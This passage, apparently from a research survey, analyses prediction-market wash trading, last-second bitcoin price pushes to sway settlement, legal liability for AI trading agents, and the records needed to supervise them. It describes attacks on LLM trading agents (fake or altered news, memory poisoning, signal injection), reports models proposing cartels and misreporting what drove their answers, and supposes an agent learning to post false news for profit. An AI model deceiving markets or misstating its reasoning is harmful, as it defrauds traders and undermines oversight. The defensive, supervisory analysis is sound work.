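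In the Manifold experiment, people chose the direction and size of every bet meant to move a price. A simple script could have placed the same bets, but the experiment provides no evidence that an AI agent would choose to mislead a market.

### Inflating the volume

High volume makes a market look popular and its price look trustworthy. Polymarket's home page also ranks markets by volume over the past 24 hours, so fake trades can attract real customers. Many wash traders probably had another motive. According to *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026), users expected Polymarket to launch its own cryptocurrency token and reward active accounts with it. Users could open many wallets without proving their identity, and trading was free during the period studied.

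In one of the clearest cases, two wallets in the same market passed the same 7,291 contracts back and forth 90 times in half an hour, creating a volume of about 656,000 contracts. They belonged to a group of 200 wallets with similar names that traded more than 116 million contracts, almost entirely with one another, and lost a total of $57.86.

Frequent buying and selling isn't enough to identify wash trading, because honest market makers do it too. Sirolly and colleagues' method looks for wallets that repeatedly close their positions and mostly trade with other wallets that do the same. Each wallet *i* starts with a score *sᵢ* between 0 and 1, the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. The method then adjusts the scores until every wallet's final score satisfies

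*xᵢ* = ½(*sᵢ* + Σ*ⱼ bᵢⱼxⱼ*),

where *bᵢⱼ* is the share of wallet *i*'s volume that it traded with wallet *j*. A wallet's final score is therefore halfway between its starting score and the average score of its trading partners.

Two wallets that always close their positions and trade only with each other both score 1. If a market maker always closes its positions, but its customers all hold their contracts to resolution and trade only with the maker, the maker scores 2/3 and its customers score 1/3. The method flags a trade when both wallets score above a threshold, which it sets separately for each market between 0.8 and 0.99, so it would not flag these honest trades.

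The method flagged 24.2% of the 29 billion contracts traded between November 2022 and October 2025. The weekly share peaked at nearly 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and rose to about 20% in early October 2025. Over the whole period, the share was 45% in sports, 17% in elections and 3% in crypto.

The overall figure is a share of contracts, not dollars, so it does not mean that a quarter of the dollar volume was fake. A wash trader can create the most volume per dollar with contracts that cost a fraction of a cent. A market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidency had a volume of 326.5 million contracts, of which the method flagged 98.5%. That market accounted for more than 1% of all contracts ever traded on Polymarket but less than 0.02% of the money.

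Nobody has a confirmed list of wash trades to check the estimate against, and Fortune reports that the researchers stress that their results are not definitive. Shared names and direct transfers between wallets support many of the flagged groups, but the method missed at least one large group they had found separately. It also flagged nothing in the main markets on the 2024 US presidential election, because no threshold there separated suspicious wallets clearly enough from the rest. The absence of flagged trades therefore doesn't show that the trading was genuine. The research firm Chaos Labs had estimated that about a third of the volume on the presidential market was wash trading.

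Other methods give much lower figures, partly because they detect simpler patterns. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* counts only trades that a wallet makes with itself and trades that two wallets quickly repeat with their roles reversed. The median share across 600 markets was 0.97%, and the highest was 22.2%. Qin and Yang searched for closed loops of up to five steps and found almost none in their comparison across categories, but they warn that nobody has validated their measure. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that 17.7% of wallets did an unusually large share of their trading with a few partners, but they accounted for only 3.9% of the money spent. This is consistent with many wallets trading very cheap contracts.

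Software almost certainly did much of this trading. In one case, 16 wallets passed a batch of 95 contracts along a chain of 985 trades. A bot following fixed rules can do that, and nothing in the trading records suggests that the operators needed AI. An LLM agent could still be misled by such trading if it uses volume to decide which prices to trust.

### Moving the price that settles a contract

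*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract that pays $1 if bitcoin's price is at least as high at the end of a five-minute period as at the start. From its launch on 12 February 2026 until August, the contract settled on a single reading from a data feed at each end of the period. The median change in bitcoin's price over five minutes was 0.066%, so a tiny movement just before the close could decide who received the dollar.

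Suppose a trader holds 20,000 contracts that pay $1 each if bitcoin's price rises, and buying bitcoin in the last few seconds before settlement would increase their chance of winning from 45% to 65%. The purchase raises the expected payout by 0.20 × $20,000 = $4,000. The payout doesn't change if the price falls back a few seconds later, so the trader can then sell the bitcoin. The cost is only the fees and the loss from buying at a price that the trader's own order has raised. If that comes to $1,000, the expected gain is $3,000.

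This removes the protection in Hanson and Oprea's argument. A trader who recognises that the late price is false may sell bitcoin and push the price back down, but someone who only bets on the correct price can lose. In Dai and colleagues' model, manipulation makes the closing bitcoin price less informative. The losers are mainly ordinary traders in the event contract.

#### How the researchers identified it

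Dai and colleagues looked for late pushes on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, whose bitcoin price closely follows the data feed. After the contract launched, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the period. The increase was 3.9 times as large when the contract was priced between 40 and 60 cents as it was at other prices. A push was most likely to change the result in that range. In those close cases, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, whereas a price change caused by real news would usually last.

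The researchers then ranked 16,073 five-minute periods by the size of the late imbalance relative to the typical imbalance earlier in the same period. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 periods, as manipulated. The ranking didn't use the contract's price or its outcome. When the market gave one side at least a 90% chance ten seconds before the close and a large late order went against it, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in normal periods.

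This comparison shows that large late orders often changed the result, but it doesn't establish why people placed them. A large order from someone who knew nothing about the contract could have the same effect. Market makers might also trade bitcoin to offset the risk of contracts they have sold. Dai and colleagues argue that this can't explain the pushes against near-certain winners, because a market maker has almost no risk to offset when a contract is nearly decided.

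To estimate the profits, the researchers selected wallets that traded in at least five manipulated periods and made at least $2,000 in them. The 821 qualifying wallets made $8.2 million in those periods over two months and roughly broke even in other periods. Market makers lost $0.6 million in the manipulated periods, and everyone else lost $7.6 million.

The $8.2 million probably includes some lucky profits. Among 243,000 wallets, some would make $2,000 by chance in any set of 1,613 periods, and their results in other periods would tend to be ordinary. A stronger test would select wallets by their profits in half of the manipulated periods and measure their profits in the other half. Some of the winning wallets may also have had nothing to do with the pushes, since there is no direct evidence of who traded on Binance.

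#### What happened after the redesign

Dai and colleagues proposed two main remedies, a longer contract and an averaged settlement price. A longer contract gives the price more time to move away from the level at which a push could change the result. In their model, each earlier bitcoin order comes from an informed trader with probability *π* and is otherwise random. After an even number of orders *n*, a push can decide the contract only if exactly half were purchases. The probability of that is

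C(*n*, *n*/2) × ((1 − *π*²)/4)^(*n*/2),

where C(*n*, *n*/2) is the number of ways to choose which half were purchases. If *π* is 0.3, the probability is 46% after 2 orders, 15% after 10 and 7% after 20. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract fits this prediction. Its late order imbalance rose by only about 7%, and the price showed no detectable reversal.

Averaging makes a late push less effective. On 7 August 2026, a few weeks after Bloomberg reported on the study, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contract on a 30-second average. It extended the average to 60 seconds a week later. A push that lasts ten seconds moves a 60-second average by a sixth as much as it moves a single reading.

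The table shows how often the less likely side won in the 79 days before the change and in 79 days under the 60-second average. Dai and colleagues measured each side's chances 10 seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one.

| Market's chance for the favourite | Old rule, large push against favourite | Old rule, normal periods | New rule, large push against favourite | New rule, normal periods |
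|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 66.3% | 40.4% | 23.5% | 46.3% |
| 60–70% | 58.8% | 32.2% | 16.0% | 32.9% |
| 70–80% | 49.4% | 18.5% | 22.5% | 24.4% |
| 80–90% | 49.2% | 10.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
| 90–100% | 27.1% | 0.7% | 2.5% | 2.0% |

Under the new rule, large late orders no longer helped the less likely side. Averaging would produce much of this result whatever the traders intended, so the change in their behaviour is better evidence of manipulation. Before the switch, the late increase in order imbalance was about 3.3 times as large in close contests as in other periods, and afterwards there was no detectable difference. The new rule didn't stop anyone from trading bitcoin, so the change suggests that many traders had been trying to change the settlement.

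The researchers also followed 921 wallets that met their profit test before the switch. These wallets had made $7.4 million in manipulated periods, but made $8,000 under the new rule. If luck had helped some of them pass the test, their profits would have been expected to fall somewhat anyway. There was little sign that manipulators had instead pushed the price throughout the full 60 seconds. Other possible remedies include settling at a random moment, limiting position sizes and taxing bitcoin trades near the close.

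Software probably placed many of the pushes, given their regular timing, but a fixed-rule bot could do this, and the study doesn't show whether any of the wallets used AI. A separate question is whether such a pattern would prove the intent that manipulation law requires.

The same incentive exists when a contract settles on a physical reading or a published report. In the airport example, a trader with 20,000 Yes contracts would gain $20,000 from a reading of 30°C instead of 29°C. Tampering with the station wouldn't require buying anything in a market, so no one could profit by trading against it. Averaging readings over time would reduce the effect of a brief disturbance, but not of a heat source left beside the station all afternoon. Settling on the median of three stations would force the manipulator to alter two of them. For a contract that depends on one website or one official's report,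 the closest equivalent is to require a second, independent source before paying.

### Feeding false information to trading agents

Altered news can make an LLM agent lose money even if no one manipulates the market or the settlement. In an experiment called Adversarial News, described in a survey by Ren and colleagues, researchers altered headlines on a single day in ways that software reads differently from a person. The trading systems' annual returns fell by an average of 3.67 percentage points and by as much as 17.7 points. FinBERT, a language model that classifies financial text, misread 67% of the headlines altered in one way and 99% of those altered in another.

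AutoRedTrader automatically wrote fake financial news stories, observed how a trading agent reacted and revised the stories to make them more effective. Of these stories, 69% reached the agent's decision and 26.7% changed its trade. If both figures are shares of all the stories, about 39% of those that reached a decision changed the trade.

An agent can be manipulated even if every number it receives is correct. In another experiment in the survey, Market Signal Injection, a competitor changed how market data was presented to an agent without changing the data, and the agent set different prices. Checking the figures against a trusted feed would not have caught the manipulation.

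An agent with a memory can also keep acting on a false story after the story is gone. In an invented example from Ren and colleagues, an agent reads an altered headline about a company on Monday, say, and stores the belief that the company's prospects have improved. It buys shares on Wednesday and again on Friday. Correcting the news feed on Tuesday would not prevent either purchase unless someone also corrected the agent's memory.

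False news can fool people too, but if an agent uses a widely available model, an attacker can test many false stories on a private copy and publish only the one that works. The copy may have different instructions or sources from the real agent, so a story that fools the copy may not fool the agent. Operators can make the attack harder by requiring confirmation from sources that don't copy one another, and by converting text to the form a person would see before the model reads it.

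A manipulator can change agents' trades without making money from it. Suppose a manipulator buys 1,000 Yes contracts at 40 cents, publishes a false story and sells them at 50 cents to agents that believe it. The manipulator makes $100 before fees. But if only a few agents read the story, or better-informed traders sell first, the price may never reach 50 cents. The price is likely to move most when many agents share a source, as in the simulation described earlier in which false comments misled a whole market.

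A manipulator can also create false information by trading. Some traders copy wallets that seem to belong to insiders, so a manipulator could make a conspicuous purchase and then sell to the copiers at a higher price. If enough manipulators imitate insiders, copying will stop being profitable, and an agent that keeps copying because it worked last year will lose money to them.

In the fake-news experiments, researchers chose the goal, and software wrote or altered what the agents read. The results show that AI agents can be manipulated and that automated systems can help carry out the manipulation. They don't show a trading agent deciding to deceive others for its own profit.

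A learning trader could in principle acquire that behaviour if its developers also let it publish posts. Suppose it holds 1,000 Yes contracts priced at 40 cents, and one of its posts leads a program that trades on social media news to buy until the price is 45 cents. The trader's holdings gain $50, so training on profit makes similar posts more likely, whether or not they are true. Rewarding the trader only for contracts it holds to resolution would remove the gain from selling at the inflated price. But the trader could still learn to lower the price with false bad news, buy Yes at 35 cents instead of 40 and hold the contracts to resolution.

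## Legal responsibility for an agent's trades

If a trading agent that learns spread false bad news and bought contracts at the lower price, US regulators could not charge the agent, because derivatives law applies to people and organisations. They would look first at the operator. The developer, the broker and the exchange have narrower duties. An operator who orders manipulation breaks federal law, and one who recklessly ignores signs of it may also break it. But if the agent discovered the tactic on its own and the operator had no reason to suspect it, probably nobody has broken the main US rules.

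### Operator, developer, broker and exchange

The Commodity Exchange Act, the main federal statute on derivatives, bans manipulating a market "directly or indirectly", so an operator can't escape liability by having a program place the orders. The Act also treats what an employee or other agent does at work as the employer's own act. Congress wrote that provision with people in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers software.

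Brokers try to allocate responsibility by contract. Robinhood's terms make customers who use AI agents responsible for monitoring the agents and for "all risk" from their trades. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), this suggests that the customer is also responsible for any civil, regulatory or criminal violation. Such terms can determine whether the customer or Robinhood bears the loss when an agent spends $5,000 instead of $500, but they can't stop a regulator from pursuing a broker or developer for breaking a rule that applies to it.

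A developer who helps someone manipulate a market is liable only if the help was deliberate, which is hard to prove. In 2018, US prosecutors charged Jitesh Thakkar, whose company had written software for the trader Navinder Sarao, with helping Sarao to spoof (place orders he intended to cancel). The jury could not agree on whether Thakkar had knowingly helped, and the government dropped the case. The developer of a general-purpose language model knows far less about what each customer will do with it than Thakkar knew about Sarao.

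Some developers may have to register as advisers. LexBlog raises the unsettled question of whether an autonomous system that recommends or places trades for retail customers is giving investment advice under securities law. The Commodity Exchange Act has a similar category, the commodity trading advisor, for people paid to advise others on derivatives. A company that sells a downloadable tool has a better argument that it isn't a commodity trading advisor than one that runs the agent and controls its customers' accounts.

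Brokers registered with the CFTC must diligently supervise how their own staff and agents handle accounts, but they don't have to approve each customer's strategy. A registered exchange must monitor its market and list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. A five-minute contract that settles on a single bitcoin price would be hard to defend under that standard. The CFTC issued an advisory on the standard earlier in 2026, according to Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*.

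In a December 2024 advisory, CFTC staff reminded the firms the agency regulates that their existing obligations apply when they use AI. The National Law Review explains that the advisory created no new duties. A firm's obligations are the same whether it uses AI directly or through another company. Someone who runs a trading agent from home usually isn't registered with the CFTC, so the advisory doesn't apply to them, but the bans on fraud and manipulation do.

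### The CFTC's authority and the dispute with the states

The CFTC's broadest ban, set out in Section 6(c)(1) of the Act and the agency's Rule 180.1, covers fraud and manipulative schemes in connection with swaps, futures and sales of commodities. A swap is a contract whose payments depend on a price or event. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2026), the CFTC applies the ban to event contracts because it considers some of them to be swaps, a view that is still being litigated.

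Most of the litigation is about gambling on sport. Kalshi argues that its sports contracts are swaps under federal supervision, so states can't apply their gambling laws to them. The CFTC supported exclusive federal authority in a brief on 17 February 2026 (Alston & Bird, 2026). Kalshi won against New Jersey in the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. In August, another appeals court sided with Nevada and ruled that trading these contracts is gambling (CBS News, *Court hands U.S. states a win*). A month later, the Sixth Circuit unanimously held that the contracts are not swaps and that federal law would not protect them from state gambling law (Tupikova, 2026, *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law*).

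The conflict escalated in late October, when the CFTC sued Utah to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi. The next day, Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies, according to Vladeck (2026) in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess*. Vladeck, who writes about the Supreme Court, expects the Court to take up the question. New Jersey has asked it to, but Gouker (2026) reports in *Kalshi Doesn't Want SCOTUS To Take Case Yet, But Nevada Does* that Kalshi urged the Court in December to wait, arguing that new CFTC rules change the case.

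If sports contracts are not swaps, the CFTC could lose its most direct way to punish an operator whose agent manipulates them. The gap would be large, since customers traded about $6 billion of sports contracts in December 2025. The agency could still argue that another part of the statute covers these contracts, and prosecutors could use wire fraud law, which applies to any kind of contract. Contracts on interest rates or bitcoin are much closer to ordinary derivatives, so the rulings threaten the CFTC's authority over them less.

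In October, the CFTC excluded licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and proposed to include event contracts in it explicitly, according to *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026). On 4 December, it approved a final rule on contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or crime. *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) explains that a contract now falls into one of these categories only if the activity determines how it settles. The CFTC then decides whether the contract is against the public interest, whereas a 2024 proposal would have banned the whole group automatically. The CFTC would therefore review a contract on whether one country will bomb another, but probably not one on the price of oil during a war.

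A day earlier, the agency had proposed limits on advertising, undisclosed paid promotion and credit-card deposits. In Gayed's account, the December measures govern which contracts exchanges may list and how they sell them, but not who is legally responsible for an agent's trades. A November rule is more useful for determining responsibility. It requires exchanges to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Investigators would still need the operator's records to learn whether the account holder or a program chose a trade.

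### Exchange rules and insider trading

Kalshi and Polymarket publish interfaces for trading programs, so using a bot isn't itself a violation. Federal regulations require registered exchanges, including Kalshi and Polymarket's US venue, to prohibit wash trading, prearranged trading and other abuses, whether a person or a program places the orders. Polymarket's international venue is not registered with the CFTC. When it let users open many wallets without proving their identity, it could not reliably enforce a ban on users trading with themselves.

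An operator with several agents can also trade with itself by accident. If one of its agents sells 100 Yes contracts at 60 cents and another buys them, the transaction looks like a wash trade in the trade record. Under federal law, a wash trade requires an intention to avoid real market risk, so an accident would not qualify. The exchange could prevent such trades by cancelling orders from the same operator before they match, but only if it knows that both accounts belong to that operator.

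In insider trading cases, the CFTC relies mainly on the misappropriation theory. According to Clifford Chance, the theory applies when a person has important nonpublic information, trades on it or passes it on in breach of a duty to its source, and has the required state of mind. Trading on private information isn't always illegal in derivatives markets. For example, an airline that plans to buy more fuel can trade oil futures before announcing the plan, because the information is its own.

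The prosecutions of a US soldier and a Google employee, mentioned earlier, concern information that people allegedly misused. Gouker reports that jury selection began in December in a case about prediction-market bets on Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent has access to its owner's work inbox. If the owner knows the inbox contains merger plans and lets the agent trade on whatever it finds, a court could call that reckless. But if the employer's software forwarded the plans there by mistake and the owner never saw them, it would be hard to show that the owner knowingly or recklessly misused them.

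After insider-trading cases involving Polymarket and Kalshi, the platforms introduced safeguards that include mandatory employment verification, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. Knowing where a customer works could help an exchange block that person from certain markets, but the exchange still would not know what the customer's agent has read.

### Ordered, reckless and unprompted manipulation

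In the earlier example, a trader who holds 20,000 bitcoin contracts pushes up bitcoin's price just before the contracts settle. An agent could place the same orders with or without its operator's instruction, and their legality in the US would depend largely on what the operator knew.

An operator who tells an agent to push a price is the easiest to prosecute. Besides Rule 180.1, the Commodity Exchange Act itself bans price manipulation. Under the traditional test, the CFTC must show that the trader could influence the price, that the price was artificial, and that the trader caused the artificial price and specifically intended to. The operator's instructions can provide much of the evidence of intent. In 2015, at the first criminal spoofing trial in the US, a programmer testified that the trader Michael Coscia had asked for software whose large orders would work like a decoy. An LLM agent's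 prompt could be even clearer evidence, since a jury can read it without an expert to explain the code.

Courts disagree about whether real trades can be manipulative when nobody lies, even if there is proof of intent. Rule 180.1 follows the securities rules, which two federal appeals courts interpreted differently in 2001. The D.C. Circuit accepted that real trades could be manipulative because of their purpose. The Third Circuit required something more, such as conduct that feeds false information into the market. The late bitcoin purchase would probably violate the rule under the D.C. Circuit's interpretation, but might not under the Third Circuit's.

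The ban on price manipulation can also be hard to enforce. In 2018, a judge rejected the CFTC's case against the trading firm DRW, which had repeatedly posted bids during the period that set a contract's settlement price. The judge found that the bids were genuine, that DRW believed the contract was worth more, and that the CFTC had not proved the resulting price was artificial. A trader who buys bitcoin five seconds before a contract settles on its price, then sells ten seconds later, would find it much harder to claim that the price had been too low.

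Recklessness is enough for liability under Rule 180.1 but not under the price-manipulation ban. Here it means carelessness so extreme that it is hard to believe the person did not know what was happening. Suppose an operator tells an agent to maximise profit and gives it both an event-contract account and a bitcoin account. If a weekly report shows that the agent buys bitcoin seconds before most closes and sells immediately afterwards, the operator is probably reckless to leave it running. Failing to read the report might only be negligent, which isn't enough, although a court can treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge. The Act's specific ban on false market reports also covers reckless disregard for the truth, so it could apply to an operator who lets an agent publish news without checking any of it.

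If the operator tested the agent sensibly, saw nothing suspicious and had no reason to expect the tactic, treating the agent's purchases as the operator's own would not establish intent. US law also doesn't recognise a program as having a state of mind that could be attributed to its owner. The operator could therefore keep the profit, at least until someone pointed out the pattern. After that, leaving the agent unchanged would look reckless or intentional.

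Courts in Singapore have faced a version of this problem with simpler software. In 2017, a fault at the crypto exchange Quoine let a program owned by the trading firm B2C2 sell ether for about 250 times its market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. The case turned partly on whether B2C2 had known that the other side was making a mistake. In 2020, most of the judges on the Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known, from writing the program until the trades, because the program always responded to the same inputs in the same way. Jonathan Mance dissented, and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have concluded on learning of the trades. The majority's approach doesn't transfer easily to an LLM agent, because no programmer chose its response to a given situation. Mance's test could apply to any software, but it addresses whether a trade should stand, not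 whether anyone should be punished.

EU law can penalize manipulation that an agent carries out without being told to more easily than US law can. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation prohibits trades that give misleading signals or produce an artificial price, with an exception for legitimate conduct. Regulators can impose administrative penalties without proving intent. The regulation covers instruments traded on European venues, so it is included here mainly for comparison. The table applies the US and EU rules to the bitcoin push, assuming that each covers the contract.

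| Operator's role | Rule 180.1 | US price-manipulation ban | EU Market Abuse Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered the push | Yes, if real trades can be manipulative without deception | Yes, if the price was artificial | Yes |
| Recklessly ignored signs of it | Yes, on the same condition | No | Yes |
| Had no reason to suspect it | Probably not | No | Possibly |

A rule that ignored intent would encourage operators to monitor their agents, but it could also punish someone who bought bitcoin for an unrelated reason and knew nothing about the contract. Regulators could instead take back the profit without imposing a penalty. That would remove the reward for failing to monitor agents if regulators detected most cases. If they detected only one in four, an operator would still keep three-quarters of the gains on average.

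### Collusion without an agreement

US competition law has a similar gap, but the missing element is an agreement rather than intent. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. The Supreme Court has said that tacit collusion is not in itself unlawful, so two market makers whose agents independently learn to punish undercutting would probably not violate Section 1.

Operators who agree to fix prices are still liable when software carries out the agreement. In 2015, the online poster seller David Topkins pleaded guilty to agreeing with competitors to coordinate their prices through algorithms. The equivalent in an event market would be two market makers who agree that neither of their agents will quote a spread of less than 4 cents.

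Rivals that use the same vendor's software fall between these cases. In 2025, the federal appeals court for the western states ruled in favour of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software, because buying the software did not in itself restrain competition between them. A trial court in Seattle had taken a stricter view of landlords who allegedly accepted a vendor's invitation to use its software together. An operator who chooses a popular market-making agent because it performs well is more like the hotels, while one who chooses it after the vendor promises that every major rival will use it and keep spreads wide is more like the landlords. A reckless operator may resemble either, because knowing that high prices are likely isn't the same as agreeing to them.

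The Federal Trade Commission can also act against unfair methods of competition, sometimes without showing an agreement. But in 1984 a federal appeals court overturned an FTC order against four makers of fuel additives whose practices had kept prices high, because the companies had acted independently and had legitimate business reasons. An FTC case against learning traders would probably face the same objection.

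EU law prohibits concerted practices as well as agreements, but it allows a firm to adapt independently to what its rivals do. In 2016, the EU's top court considered a case in which the administrator of a shared online booking system had sent Lithuanian travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The court said that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they objected or otherwise distanced themselves. If a vendor announced that its next update would keep spreads wide, operators who read the announcement and installed the update might be in a similar position. An operator who never read the announcement could not be presumed to know its contents.

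In the vending-machine simulations, some language models proposed cartels by email. Such emails make an agreement easier to find, but it is harder to attribute than if two sales managers had written them, when they would look like a conspiracy. US courts have held companies liable for price-fixing by employees who disobeyed their instructions. If courts treated an agent like an employee, its operator could therefore be liable even after telling it not to collude. To hold operators liable for an agent treated as a tool, courts would have to find that the operators themselves had agreed.

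### European trading rules and American bank guidance

The EU also regulates trading algorithms before anything goes wrong. According to Ren and colleagues, its rules, known as RTS 6, require investment firms to test algorithms before deployment, apply limits to orders before they reach the market, monitor trading in real time and keep records. The tests must show, among other things, that an algorithm does not behave in unintended ways. When firms deploy an algorithm, they must limit the number of instruments it trades, the size and number of its orders, and the positions it holds. They must also be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately. If an agent learned to manipulate a market by itself, a European regulator could examine whether the firm had met these duties without having to determine anyone's intent.

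Ren and colleagues report that the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, considers firms fully responsible for the third-party algorithms they use and extends its expectations on governance and explainability to AI. This gives firms a reason to reject a vendor that won't explain how its agent works. Complying may be harder when the agent relies on a language model that its provider updates remotely, because the version trading may not be the version the firm tested.

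RTS 6 applies to investment firms, and someone running a bot from home usually isn't one. But a firm that gives customers direct electronic access to a market must apply controls to their orders, so the rules affect some of those bots indirectly. In 2015 the CFTC proposed a comparable approach, called Regulation AT, which would have required some algorithmic traders to register, test their software and keep its source code available for inspection. The agency abandoned the proposal in 2020 and adopted broader principles that make exchanges responsible for preventing disruption from electronic trading.

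American bank regulators have left AI agents out of their newest guidance on models. SR 26-2, which the Federal Reserve issued in April 2026 with a matching bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, replaced the standard that banks had used for more than a decade to validate and monitor their models. Ren and colleagues note that it excludes both generative and agentic AI, which it describes as novel and rapidly evolving. A bank's agent is still subject to the law on fraud and manipulation, but the guidance doesn't cover how the bank should validate it. Even without the exclusion, the guidance would not have applied to most traders on Kalshi or Polymarket.

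The CFTC may write rules of its own. In May, its chairman, Michael Selig, suggested that AI used for trading or financial advice would need guardrails, according to *AI governance rules coming soon, says CFTC chair*. EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026) reports that at a forum on 28 October, Selig asked whether an agent's developer should register, who is responsible for the agent's actions and how regulators could identify the customer behind its trades. Registering developers would give the CFTC fewer parties to supervise than registering operators, but developers often can't see what their customers' agents are trading. Operators can, but there may be thousands of them, many without the skill to test the software they run.

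## Records and controls for supervising trading agents

Supervising an agent requires records of what it did and a way to stop it, whoever is legally responsible for it. A supervisor can examine a single order, one agent over time, or all the agents in a market. Suppose an agent buys 500 Yes contracts at 60 cents. A supervisor reviewing the order would ask whether the operator had allowed a $300 purchase and what information prompted it. Reviewing the agent would mean reading months of its orders, which might reveal that it doubles its stake after every loss. Reviewing all the agents would mean checking how many others bought the same contract that hour, which requires more than this agent's records.

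### Tracing one Polymarket trade

Early on 3 January 2026, US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, and a Polymarket account opened eight days earlier made about $410,000. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit*, the account belonged to Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a soldier who had helped plan the operation. Prosecutors allege that he staked about $33,000 on 13 Yes bets. Nothing in the charges suggests that an AI agent was involved, but the case shows how much an investigator can learn from public data.

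The blockchain records the trades themselves in detail. Four Pillars' *Unmasking the Maduro Insider on Polymarket* used it to reconstruct the wallet's purchases in the market on Maduro's removal. Starting on 31 December, the wallet spent about $6,300 at an average price of 7.2 cents. It then spent $20,000 in three purchases between 1:38 and 2:58 a.m. on 3 January. If those times are in UTC, it was still the evening of 2 January in Washington.

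The record also lists the wallets on the other side of the trade. Polynode, a data provider, explains that an order filled by several sellers produces one entry for each seller and another for the whole purchase. The entry for the whole purchase lists Polymarket's own exchange contract as the taker, so a careless reader could mistake the platform for the seller.

None of this identifies the owner. GBH's *A $400,000 profit on Maduro's capture raises insider trading questions on Polymarket* (2026) reported that online sleuths had tried to identify the owner and failed, and that the account had changed its display name to a string of letters and numbers. A viral theory linked the wallet to the co-founder of a crypto company by matching the times and sizes of transfers. The analytics firm Bubblemaps found that the same assumptions would match about 20 other wallets, according to Whale Alert's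 *Bubblemaps refutes viral claim linking large Polymarket ‘Yes’ bet to WLFI cofounder* (2026).

Private records were more useful. Polymarket says it identified the user and referred the matter to prosecutors, according to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026). The charges also cite emails registered to his accounts and a request that Polymarket delete his account. Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Charge Army Soldier for Prediction Markets Insider Trading* describes a money trail that began with about $35,000 paid into a dormant account at a crypto exchange.

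If an agent had placed the bets, investigators would have needed more than the owner's name. A signed order on Polymarket has fields for the terms of the trade, metadata and the "builder", the outside app that submitted the order. It has no field for the model, its instructions, the information it read or the person who approved the trade. The order would look the same whether the owner told the agent to bet on Maduro's removal or the agent found the plans in the owner's inbox and bet on its own.

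*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) reports a similar gap on another blockchain, Base. The paper examines 1,193 transactions that appeared to use x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. The public data recorded who paid, who received the money, how much and when, but not whether anyone had authorised the software to pay or whether the service arrived.

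### What it takes to reconstruct a decision

Ren and colleagues propose a simple test of an agent's records, which is whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision without relying on the agent's account of it. The reviewer would need five things:

- the information the agent used, with the time it arrived
- the agent's reasoning
- a link from the order to its purpose and authorisation
- the version and settings of the model
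- any human approval or override

No study in Ren and colleagues' survey records all five, and the closest record three. Alpha Arena, for example, kept each model's inputs, reasoning and orders. Ren and colleagues call their classification provisional. Their survey covers published research, so trading firms may keep fuller records in private.

Reviewing an agent over time also requires a history of its memory and holdings. Suppose an agent on Kalshi orders 1,000 Yes contracts and only 800 fill, but its memory records all 1,000 as bought. If it later buys 1,000 No contracts to close the position, it ends up with 200 unintended No contracts. Prediction Arena guarded against this by comparing its accounts with the exchange's after every cycle. In TradeTrap, an experiment in the survey, researchers tampered with an agent's record of its own state, and the agent lost 61% without triggering the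 usual risk controls.

Records should include an agent's stated reason for an order, but supervisors should test that reason because a language model's explanation may not match the process that produced the order. Ren and colleagues cite a study of financial classification in which models misreported which inputs had driven their answers. Even a faithful explanation may not reveal a problem. In a pricing experiment, the model whose reasoning was most faithful to its decisions still charged more than the competitive price.

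Suppose an agent says it bought Yes at 2:05 because of a new poll. The operator can check its logs to see whether it had opened the poll by then. If it had, the operator can rerun the decision many times with and without the poll, as in the earlier test for inside information. The explanation is helpful because the reviewer can use it to decide what to check.

Rerunning a decision works best with a consistent agent, and frontier models are only fairly consistent. Ren and colleagues report that these models were 50–96% repeatable on identical inputs. That range comes from an early version of *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026), which has since dropped one of its three tasks because of inconsistent data. In the other two, which used invented compliance alerts and data errors, models hosted by Google and Anthropic made the same decision in all three runs on 64–94% of cases.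 Some of that agreement may be artificial, because the software filled in a default answer whenever it couldn't read the model's.

Newer models' decisions look steadier, but the steps behind them still vary between runs. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 such cases (*DFAH-Bench*, 2026). About 95% of Terra's decisions and 94% of Sonnet's matched the most common decision for the case. One differing run in three lowers a case's score by only a third, so each model probably gave inconsistent decisions on about one case in six. The full sequence of lookups, including what the model searched for and found, matched only 52% of the time for Terra and 45% for Sonnet.

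In one case, Sonnet used the same four tools in the same order and reached the same decision in all three runs. But in one run it worded a search differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found a note on 50 earlier cases. Each of these tasks had three possible answers. A trading order also has a price and a size, so exact repeats are probably rarer in trading.

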